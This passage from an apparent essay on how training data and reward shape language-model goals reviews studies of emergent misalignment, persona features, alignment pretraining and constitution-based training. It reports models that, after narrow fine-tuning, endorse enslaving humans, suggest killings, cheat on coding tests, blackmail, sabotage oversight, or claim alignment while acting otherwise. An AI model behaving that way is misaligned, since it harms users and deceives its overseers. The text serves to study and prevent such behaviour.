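The rule also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about their quality. Asghari and colleagues' system instead uses what it has learned so far to choose the next question, which may be why they expect so much more from a million comparisons. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests a similar benefit from collecting fresh feedback during training. If a developer divides the training into *k* rounds and trains a new reward model before each, the predicted final score rises by β*d* ln *k*, provided α and β stay the same across rounds. The agents that played endless rallies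 in Pong lacked fresh feedback, which corrects the reward model on the answers the policy has begun to give.

All of these measurements treat the gold model's judgement as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues note that what real people choose also differs from what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If a real grasp and a fake one look the same in the clips, comparing more clips like these will not teach the hand to grasp the ball.

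## Narrow fine-tuning that changes a model's whole character

Training data that contains only computer programs can change how a model behaves on subjects unrelated to programming. This happens even though such data, unlike people's comparisons of two answers, seems to contain no information about what people want.

### Six thousand flawed programs

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment first reported in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or warning. In one example, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

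The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored the answers for harm and coherence. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The harmful answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion of a contract killing to someone tired of their husband. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

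The 20% rate depends on the choice of questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the researchers had picked the eight questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on three other kinds of data, and none of these models became misaligned in a similar way:

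- Secure code written for similar requests.
- Examples of an assistant agreeing to harmful requests. This model complied when users asked for something harmful, but didn't show the same broad misalignment. The model trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests.
- The same insecure code, but with users who had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

The teaching version is the most informative because it used the same code and changed only the request. Betley and colleagues suggest that the result depends on the intention the assistant appears to have.

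Bayes' rule shows how this could work. Suppose a model starts with odds of one in a million that the assistant it is imitating is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious assistant puts an undisclosed flaw in half of its programs, while an honest one does so by mistake in 1%. Each flawed program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so four are enough to make malice the likelier explanation (50⁴ = 6.25 million). If the user has asked for the flaw, honest and malicious assistants both supply it, so the factor is 1 and the odds don't change even after 6,000 programs. Real networks learn far more slowly, but the calculation fits the pattern in the controls.

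A remedy called inoculation uses the same idea. Developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that this cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero in a Qwen2.5 model.

### Characters learned from text

The leading explanation is that the model could already simulate a bad character before fine-tuning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Fine-tuning on flawed code could then bring out a different character.

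Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, in this case 2.1 million, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad data, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether the model's answers became harmful.

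Ten features stood out. The most powerful, the "toxic persona" feature, activates most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text. Several others activate on sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The feature was noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though no harmful answers appeared in the tests at that level.

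*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) reports similar features in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. Fine-tuning on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made these models give misaligned answers 17–35% of the time. In one model, strengthening a single feature raised the rate from near zero to 62% without any fine-tuning on harmful advice. Strengthening features picked at random had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features that looked relevant had the expected effect, so a plausible label is weak evidence that a feature controls behaviour.

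The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the effective features, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) shows that human writing can cause misalignment too, using unpopular answers from an online chemistry forum. Answers may work more reliably than stories because they show how an assistant behaves, while a story about a villain only describes someone else.

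Very small changes to a model are enough to produce this effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it with a rank-1 adapter in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Drake and Eberstadt found a case in which a small adapter did more damage than full training. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on the insecure code. With a low-rank adapter, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when training could adjust every weight.

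They explain this by suggesting that an adapter with little capacity takes a shortcut. It reduces its prediction errors by making the assistant a worse character, which makes all kinds of flawed code more likely. Full training has enough capacity to learn the flaws themselves without this shortcut. This doesn't hold for all data, because full training on bad medical advice made over 20% of the model's answers misaligned. The study also covers only one family of models, and some results come from a single training run.

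### The same effect from reward

Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers and a grader rewarded inaccurate ones. They did separate training runs for programming, health, law and car maintenance. These models also became misaligned on unrelated questions, and more so as training went on. The researchers conclude that broad misalignment must be "easy to specify", because a single number per answer was enough to produce it.

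The effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training, perhaps because it already gave harmful answers more often. After training, some models mentioned another identity in their written reasoning, such as a "bad boy persona".

Rewarding a model for cheating gives less consistent results. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites two other studies in which learning to cheat led to broad misalignment.

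### Model size and type of data

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect of the flaws from that of fine-tuning in general. Training on insecure code caused misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned in both training runs. Three more did in one run. The correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67, though it depended mainly on the few largest models.

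A link with size would make sense if fine-tuning selects something learned in pretraining, since larger models learn more about people from text. But when Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, even the small ones, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The models may have learned some of this directly from the advice, because the questions about harm and safety resemble medical advice more than they resemble code.

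Whether developers can avoid the problem by stopping training early also depends on the data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs on code, the models had learned 93% of the task on average before they became misaligned. With medical advice, stopping early enough to avoid misalignment always meant learning less than 90% of the task. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rose as a model got better at predicting its training data. They tried several training schedules on risky financial advice, and none produced much less misalignment for the same amount of learning.

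The share of bad data also matters. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers in training sets of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, and when 75% were wrong for code.

"Whole character" also overstates what changes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used the original model's internal features to measure how close 822 ordinary questions were to the fine-tuning data. Across 12 combinations of model and data, questions further from the data tended to get less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting medical advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which misalignment depends more on the kind of task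 than on its topic.

Li and colleagues also doubt that one internal direction represents bad character in general. When they removed the direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. Domingues and colleagues tested eight models and 13 datasets for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and found that models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour could misbehave in very different ways. Fine-tuning can probably bring out many different bad characters, or parts of characters.

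Another explanation, proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. This may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

### Reversing the change

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it further on secure ones. After about 120 examples, its rate of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of training on correct health advice lowered it to 0.5%, although the insecure programs had nothing to do with health. Neither recovery was complete. In a wider test, some kinds of bad behaviour remained more common than before the insecure-code training, and the model trained on health advice still wrote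 more insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after only 40 examples of good financial advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could make the model misaligned again. Some of the apparent change in character may therefore have been a change in the form of the answers.

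A model that gives few misaligned answers in tests may still misbehave in other situations. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which models passed the standard tests after corrective training but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Direct interventions can make misalignment worse. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the misaligned character while it trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%.

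### Cheap in either direction

The insecure code was a dense signal. If each of the 6,000 programs had 100 tokens and each token carried one bit, the programs would contain 600,000 bits. But nearly all of that information was about programming, and the teaching version contained the same programs but didn't have the same effect. The amount of information therefore can't explain why the model's answers about power, money and marriage changed. They changed because of the little that the examples implied about the assistant.

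This supports the view that a goal can be a short pointer to something the model has already learned. GPT-4o had learned in pretraining what malice looks like in a conversation about marriage, so fine-tuning didn't have to teach it. The experiment also counts against step 2 of the argument, which traces goals to reward, because Betley and colleagues changed the model's behaviour by training it to predict text.

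The result is much less reassuring about safety, because if a small amount of indirect evidence can select a good character, it can also select a bad one, and the developer may not notice that evidence in the data. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports the favourable case, in which training a model on only two areas of safety also made it safer in others.

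The experiments also complicate step 4, the claim that capabilities generalise further than goals. The bad disposition spread from programs to subjects that the training never mentioned, so in that sense it generalised very far, though nobody had intended it. Learning one bad habit also brought others with it, much as good traits strengthened one another in OpenAI's experiment. This is further evidence against Bensinger's view of partly learned goals.

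### A new role or a new goal

A model can sound like a villain without pursuing a goal, and several findings are consistent with a change of role or style. Betley and colleagues describe the harmful behaviour as "diffuse" and "non-goal-directed". Most of their fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were harmless, and harmful ones became more common when the prompt asked for an answer in the form of code. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the toxic persona feature, many of the model's answers read like a comic villain's lines.

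A fine-tuned model's description of itself doesn't always match its behavior. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that models trained on bad medical or financial advice tended to describe themselves as misaligned. Those trained on bad legal or security advice were among the most harmful, but consistently described themselves as aligned.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared emergent misalignment directly with role-play. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, to play historical people such as Darwin, and another copy on bad medical advice. They then used three tests:

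- A probe, a simple classifier trained to distinguish true from false statements by the model's internal activity, scored false claims on a scale where 0 is typical of falsehoods and 1 of truths.
- The researchers put a false claim in the model's mouth, replied that many experts disagree, and checked whether the model defended it.
- They asked a further question whose answer depended on the false claim.

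They also tried a more intensive method of character training, which teaches a model to answer according to a written description of a person's outlook and then to describe itself as that person.

| Training | Rise in the probe's score for false claims | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play examples | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
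| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The role-playing models often backed down while staying in character, as an actor might. The model trained on medical advice defended false claims more often than true ones (56% versus 35%), and its probe scores rose most for claims that denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible. The comparison isn't exact, because the historical characters and the misaligned model were tested on different claims. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that a probe may measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true.

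These results suggest that emergent misalignment goes deeper than ordinary role-play. But they concern what the model treats as true, which is part of its world model, and don't show what its goals are. They also suggest that training on a narrow fault can distort both the world model and the disposition, so the two are harder to separate in a language model than the argument from bits assumes.

Testing for a goal requires watching what a model does. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) includes scenarios in which a model could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. These scenarios come closer to testing action than questions about ruling the world do, but the model has no tools to carry out its choice.

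A stronger test would give the model tools and a long task in which causing harm takes several steps. If the model took a harmful step 20% of the time, regardless of its earlier steps, it would complete a five-step harmful plan about once in 3,000 attempts (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). A model with a harmful goal should continue much more reliably once it has begun, and look for another route if the first is blocked.

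Persistence alone wouldn't prove that the model has a goal, because a model playing a villain may stay in character for the rest of a conversation. Testers could stop the task halfway, remove the conversation, and give the unfinished work to a fresh copy of the model with only a neutral description of the situation. A goal would be the better explanation if the copy resumed the harmful plan, and did so in tasks that looked nothing like the fine-tuning data, while a role would better explain harm that stopped when the cues disappeared. A model with access to real systems could still do serious damage while playing a harmful role.

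## Values taught through text and through reward

Training on the insecure code changed a model's character by accident, but developers can also use text to shape character deliberately. If goals generalise badly because reward carries too few bits, teaching values through text prediction should help, since the model would be corrected on every word about values, as it is for facts. The household robot, for example, could be trained on thousands of stories in which a robot leaves the plates alone because it promised to.

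### Labels on good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tried an early version of teaching values through text. They pretrained models with 124 million weights on 3.32 billion tokens and used an automatic classifier to score every sentence, for example by how likely it was to be offensive. Their most successful method put a marker before each sentence that labelled it as good or bad. The model learned to predict both kinds of sentence, and the researchers gave it the "good" marker when generating text.

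Text from an ordinary model had an average toxicity score of 0.0141, on a scale where 1 means certainly toxic. With the markers, the average fell to 0.0011. The model with markers did about as well as the ordinary one on language tests, but a similar model trained on code did worse at programming.

The markers carried little information. If a sentence averages 25 tokens, a marker with two possible values adds at most 0.04 bits per token, compared with the Oxford estimate of 3 bits per token for the text itself. But each marker labels a whole sentence as good or bad, so the model can learn the difference from all its training text.

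Korbak and colleagues also tried two reinforcement learning methods that used the same scores to give better sentences more weight in training. These methods reduced toxicity only slightly, and they reduced the model's abilities more than the markers did. Since the scores were the same, the amount of feedback can't explain why the markers worked better. A likely reason is that markers let a model learn from bad sentences without imitating them when it writes.

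Starting the feedback later also gave worse results. On a task that penalised personal information such as email addresses, the model produced 1.3 items per thousand characters when feedback ran throughout pretraining, 1.8 when it covered only the last half, and 2.3 when it covered only the last tenth. Models that got feedback later also got less of it, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

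A model trained on text marked "good" or "bad" learns what good text looks like but doesn't prefer it, because the "bad" marker would make it produce bad text instead. The choice between them takes one bit, which is about the least information that can pick out a value.

### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

A language model also learns from text how AI systems tend to behave, and may draw on this when it acts as one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) compared four models whose training data differed in its content about AI. Each had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, this included 5.5 billion tokens (about 1%) of synthetic articles, stories and research papers. One model's documents described AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations, while the other's described them behaving badly.

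The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations, such as designing its own successor. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the questions drawn from articles, but not those in 1,503 questions drawn from textbooks. The table gives the rate of bad choices before any training in conversation:

| What the model had read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
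|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AI systems | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AI systems | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and it also helped on the textbook questions. But the training was very repetitive. The researchers generated about 2,800 good documents (roughly 2 million tokens) for each article question, although recording the right choice between two actions takes one bit.

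All four models then had the same further training on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons of answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read only ordinary web text. The model that had read good examples lost about 4 points on tests of general ability. Tice and colleagues also found that documents with such examples did not protect a model from emergent misalignment.

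A much smaller amount of text did nearly as well. One model got only 500 million tokens of good examples, in the last 1% of its training on text. After training on the conversations and comparisons, it made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that got 11 times as many tokens of good examples throughout pretraining.

Timing mattered more in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026). A language model read part of each of 51 million documents and added a short moral comment in the first person, following a written constitution. The comments made up 2.7 billion of the 500 billion tokens in a pretraining run. One 3-billion-weight model trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only at the end, but both trained on the same set of tokens.

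The model with early comments followed the constitution better. It also made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike those in its training, such as whether to report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. The model with late comments did no better on these dilemmas than models without comments, although it was harder to trick into helping with harmful requests. On risky choices, early comments beat late ones by 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 points in a smaller pair of models. Both models in each pair learned from the same tokens, so the number of bits can't account for the difference.

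### Whether the effect lasts

These experiments did not include the long reinforcement learning that produces a modern reasoning model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added it. The researchers started with a pretrained model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason, partly through reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

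The copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. On more realistic conversational tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents scored similarly in all but two cases. In one of the exceptions, which tested concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on bad documents did better. Both copies did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have made the subject more prominent for the model, however the AI systems in them behaved.

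When the three copies acted as agents, their average scores no longer differed significantly. The tests covered secret rule-breaking and included programming tasks that the models could pass only by cheating. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or the documents may have come too late in training. Tice and colleagues got a large effect from 500 million tokens at the end of training, so neither explanation is obviously enough.

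Other evidence suggests that early learning is durable. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which uses document training to teach values about animals, cites a finding that further fine-tuning quickly erases fine-tuned behaviour but leaves behaviour learned in pretraining much more intact. Whether values learned from text survive may therefore depend on what later training rewards as well as how much later training there is.

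### When examples contradict the documents

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for language models that resembles CoinRun. The model chooses one of five ships for a trading voyage. It can follow a seven-rule charter or maximise profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit.

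Both copies then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In later cases where the two favoured different ships, the copy that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the other copy chose the more profitable ship 92% of the time. In terms of Bayes' rule, the documents set the starting odds of the two goals, and the examples did not change those odds because they fitted both goals.

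The researchers then repeated the training with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to favour profit over the charter. The copy trained on documents about the charter now followed it only 13% of the time. The paper puts the changed examples at 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another, so the documents were at least 2,000 times as long. Each choice among five ships carries at most 2.3 bits, so all 164 carry at most 381 bits. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's levels had a similarly large effect.

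An ideal learner might have switched too. Suppose the documents had made the charter a million times as likely as profit to be the intended goal, and a dispatcher who follows the charter picks the most profitable ship by mistake one time in ten. Each changed example would then favour profit by 10 to 1, and six of them would cancel the effect of the documents. So the documents may have taught the model a great deal, even though direct evidence of what the developers wanted outweighed it. This is worrying because real training data contain errors, and here an error rate of 2% was enough to reverse the model's behaviour.

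Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. They fine-tuned models on choices that followed five of the charter's rules, and only the documents covered the other two. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two rules 53% of the time after training on documents about the charter and 19% after training on unrelated text. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the figures were 37% and 26%. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced documents that showed dispatchers obeying the two rules with general descriptions of the rules, so part of the benefit came from examples in the documents rather than from stated principles.

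### Reasons as well as rules

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that explains why the company wants its model Claude to behave in certain ways. The earlier one focused on explicit principles and guardrails, according to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026).

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured what training on reasons can do. Their tests put Claude in fictional situations where it could advance its goals by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations:

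| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar temptations, which the model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more explanation of the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model did the right thing in every example in the second row, but these examples helped only a little. Adding ethical reasoning to the answers helped far more, with about the same number of tokens. The advice conversations were the most efficient, even though the user faced the dilemma and the model had no action to take. They also gave the best results on a broader set of tests for misaligned behaviour.

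The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of reasons. To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to people, then removed those instructions before training. The answers may therefore have expressed better values as well as more reasons. For the advice conversations, most of the benefit depended on a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%.

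A large collection of texts about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AI systems, also lowered the rate of blackmail in one test from 65% to 19%, although the texts weren't written for that test. Larger collections continued to help up to about 350 million tokens. The bandwidth argument predicts this, but the larger collections also differed in content, because they weren't random extensions of the smaller ones.

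Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that these improvements survived reinforcement learning. Versions of a smaller Claude model that began with better behaviour kept their lead throughout. That training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct mathematics and code. One possible explanation for both results is that values learned from text last when later rewards also favour them and fade otherwise, but the two companies also used different models and documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating.

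### Rewarding good character

If sparse feedback were the main obstacle, rewarding good behaviour should work poorly outside the training situations. The strongest evidence against this is an OpenAI study in which rewarding beneficial traits improved results on 44 of 53 tests. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) chose fifteen traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model combined these traits with twelve fields to write realistic conversations, each with its own criteria for a good answer.

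These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and the other 95% was ordinary training data. The comparison model had the same starting point and used the same amount of computation, but trained only on ordinary data. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not prepare either model with documents about the desired behaviour.

The average improvement across the 53 tests was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The average improvement was 3.6 points on the 16 tests with data from real use of OpenAI's products.

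The researchers tested transfer between fields in both directions. When the beneficial conversations were only about health, the model improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On impossible programming tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. When the conversations left out health and science, the model still improved on health tests.

A further experiment used the same conversations, in the same share of the training, but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the beneficial traits. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved results on seven of ten representative tests, while this reward produced no significant improvement on any of them, so the improvement came from what the reward favoured.

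By a rough estimate, this kind of training might need little information. If a run includes 100,000 attempts at such conversations and each gets a score from 1 to 10, the scores carry at most 332,000 bits, as much as about 110,000 tokens of text at 3 bits each. Tice and colleagues used 5.5 billion tokens. But the model that received the rewards had already learned from text what honesty and caution are, and the grader needed written criteria to recognise them.

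The gains could have causes other than better character. The model trained on beneficial traits refused more often, in 23.9% of alignment tests against 13.2% for the comparison model, and in 2.7% of everyday conversations against 1.5%. Refusals don't explain all of the gains, because the model also scored higher on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases that neither model refused. It may also have become better at recognising tests, but the gains on data from real use make this less likely to be the full explanation.

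The tests may also have been less independent of the training than they look. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test for cheating at programming and a training conversation about honesty could depend on the same tendency. They see this as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits influence many kinds of behaviour. But across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, scores on different alignment tests had an average correlation of only 0.11, so a single trait of "being aligned" can't explain most of the variation.

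The beneficial traits held up fairly well against harmful prompts and fine-tuning. When a prompt told the models to play a harmful medical adviser, the average score of the model with beneficial traits fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the comparison model's fell by 0.25. After the researchers fine-tuned a model with beneficial traits to give bad medical advice, its scores on three tests outside health fell by an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for a model that had received no reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning might have provided some of this protection, since these two models differed in more than the beneficial conversations.

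### Holding values or predicting those who hold them

A model that has read about honest AI systems can predict what one would do, but several findings suggest that it can still fail to act that way itself.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in a test scenario had a different name. After training on the constitution, Claude also answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this difference remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5. Minder and colleagues found that early moral comments helped less when the later training conversations were in a different voice. The model had learned the values of the character who wrote the comments, but it still had to learn that the assistant was that character.

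The trading experiment shows the same problem in a model's actions. After fine-tuning with the 164 changed examples, GLM-4.5-Air endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, but its choices usually broke it. Another model, which wrote out its reasoning, sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit. Asking either model about its values would have been misleading.

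Baines and colleagues ran a better test, in which they raised the price of the ship that the charter required relative to the cheapest one. Without the changed examples, the model followed the charter about as often at higher prices as at lower ones. With them, it followed the charter less often as the price rose. People similarly learn more about someone's honesty from what that person will give up for it than from hearing them say it is important. But a model could pass this test by predicting a dispatcher who never compromises, so the test measures how firmly the behaviour holds but doesn't show why.

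A model trained with reward to show beneficial traits may likewise have learned only what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing a model's beliefs about the grader could help settle whether it has. Researchers could train a model this way, convince one copy that graders now reward flattery and another that they still reward honesty, and compare how honest the copies are.

### Separating density from content

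None of these studies varies the density of the signal while keeping its content the same. OpenAI's two experiments come closest to comparing text with reward, because both included programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. On these tasks, documents about good behaviour made no consistent difference, while rewards for good behaviour in health conversations helped considerably. But the documents were mostly fiction and news about AI systems, while the rewards applied to the model's own answers to realistic requests. The two experiments also used different models, and the rest of the training differed.

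Kutasov and colleagues turned documents about the constitution into conversations in which a person asks about Claude's values and Claude answers with nearly the same information. The documents were better at teaching facts about the constitution, but the two formats gave more similar results on open-ended questions about values. Since the model predicts tokens in both cases, the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of the density of the training signal.

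The same researchers report that they also used their prompts about ethical temptations for reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, and saw "similar effects", but they don't give figures for a direct comparison. If the effects are similar, a sparse signal can teach roughly the same behaviour as a dense one when the situations are the same.

In the trading experiment, the training method did matter. Baines and colleagues taught a Gemma model with 26 billion weights the task using cases consistent with both following the charter and seeking profit. When the model learned from demonstrations, reading about the charter beforehand raised its rate of following the charter by 34 percentage points. When it learned from reward without writing out its reasoning, reading about the charter added only 8 points, and the model came to prefer profit. Neither the demonstrations nor the rewards showed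 which goal was right, so the difference must come from how each method changes the model. Reward may have strengthened whatever the model already tended to try, and comparing prices may have been easier than applying seven rules.

On-policy distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token that a student model writes, would allow a cleaner experiment. The teacher could be a model that reliably shows some value, such as admitting its mistakes. One student would receive the teacher's score for each token, and another would receive only the total for each answer. Both students would answer the same prompts, and the teacher would judge their answers in the same way, but the first student would receive hundreds of times as many scores.

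The student with separate scores would almost certainly learn faster, as in Thinking Machines' mathematics experiments. To find out whether denser feedback also affects how well a value generalises, researchers would have to train both students until they admitted mistakes equally often in familiar situations, then test them in unfamiliar ones. If the student with separate scores did better there, sparse reward would be part of the reason goals generalise badly. If the two did equally well, denser feedback would mainly speed up training.

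## Brains, evolution and built-in rewards

People on both sides of the argument appeal to the human brain. A child learns how the world works mostly by watching, listening and touching. Starting with only built-in drives and reactions, the same child grows up to care about friends, fairness and reputation. This suggests a few built-in signals can produce elaborate goals. But evolution selected those signals because they helped people leave descendants, and people now use contraception, so the goals people develop can differ from the outcome evolution selected for.

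### More synapses than seconds

LeCun's case for learning by prediction relied partly on Hinton's calculation that a brain has about 100,000 synapses to set for every second of life (10¹⁴ synapses over 10⁹ seconds). Hinton includes the sense of body position among the senses that supply this much information (*Geoffrey Hinton AMA*, 2016). A reward of one bit per second would supply one bit per 100,000 synapses.

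The calculation assumes that learning has to set the strength of every synapse, and a later experiment by Hinton casts doubt on that. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2022), Hinton counts each eye fixation as one training example. A person makes perhaps 10 billion fixations, so the brain has about 10,000 synapses per example. Hinton trained a network with a similar ratio, about half a billion weights for 60,000 labelled images of handwritten digits, and the network still worked. A label that picks one of ten digits carries at most 3.3 bits, so the labels carried about 200,000 bits in total, or one for every 2,500 weights. Hinton's explanation is that the network soon makes no errors on its training images and then stops learning.

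Counting synapses therefore overstates how much information a learner needs. But recognising digits is a far smaller task than learning how the world works, so reward might still provide far too little information to replace the senses.

### What fits in a genome

People have to learn most of what they know, because the genome is too small to hold much of it. *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025) reports that similar regions of the two genomes are about 98.6% identical and that the differences add up to 44 million letters. That implies a sequence of about 3.1 billion letters (44 million / 0.014). DNA has four letters, so each carries at most 2 bits.

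| Source or store of information | Bits |
|---|---|
| Reward, at one bit per second for 10⁹ seconds | 1 billion |
| Human genome | 6.3 billion |
| Senses, at 100,000 bits per second for 10⁹ seconds | 100 trillion |
| Synapses, at one bit each | 100 trillion |

The brain has about 16,000 synapses for every bit in the genome, and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Genes can still lay out a huge number of connections by repeating a pattern. Chen and Macosko (2026) note in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* that the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, doubled in size relative to a chimpanzee's in only 6 million years, mainly by adding copies of the same basic units. But a repeated pattern can't specify the strength of each individual connection.

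The limit applies to goals too, because genes build the circuits that produce pleasure and pain. However many rewards a person receives, they can't carry more information about what those circuits favour than went into building them. Human motives must therefore come from at most a few billion inherited bits, and probably far fewer, together with what each person learns.

### Learning and steering

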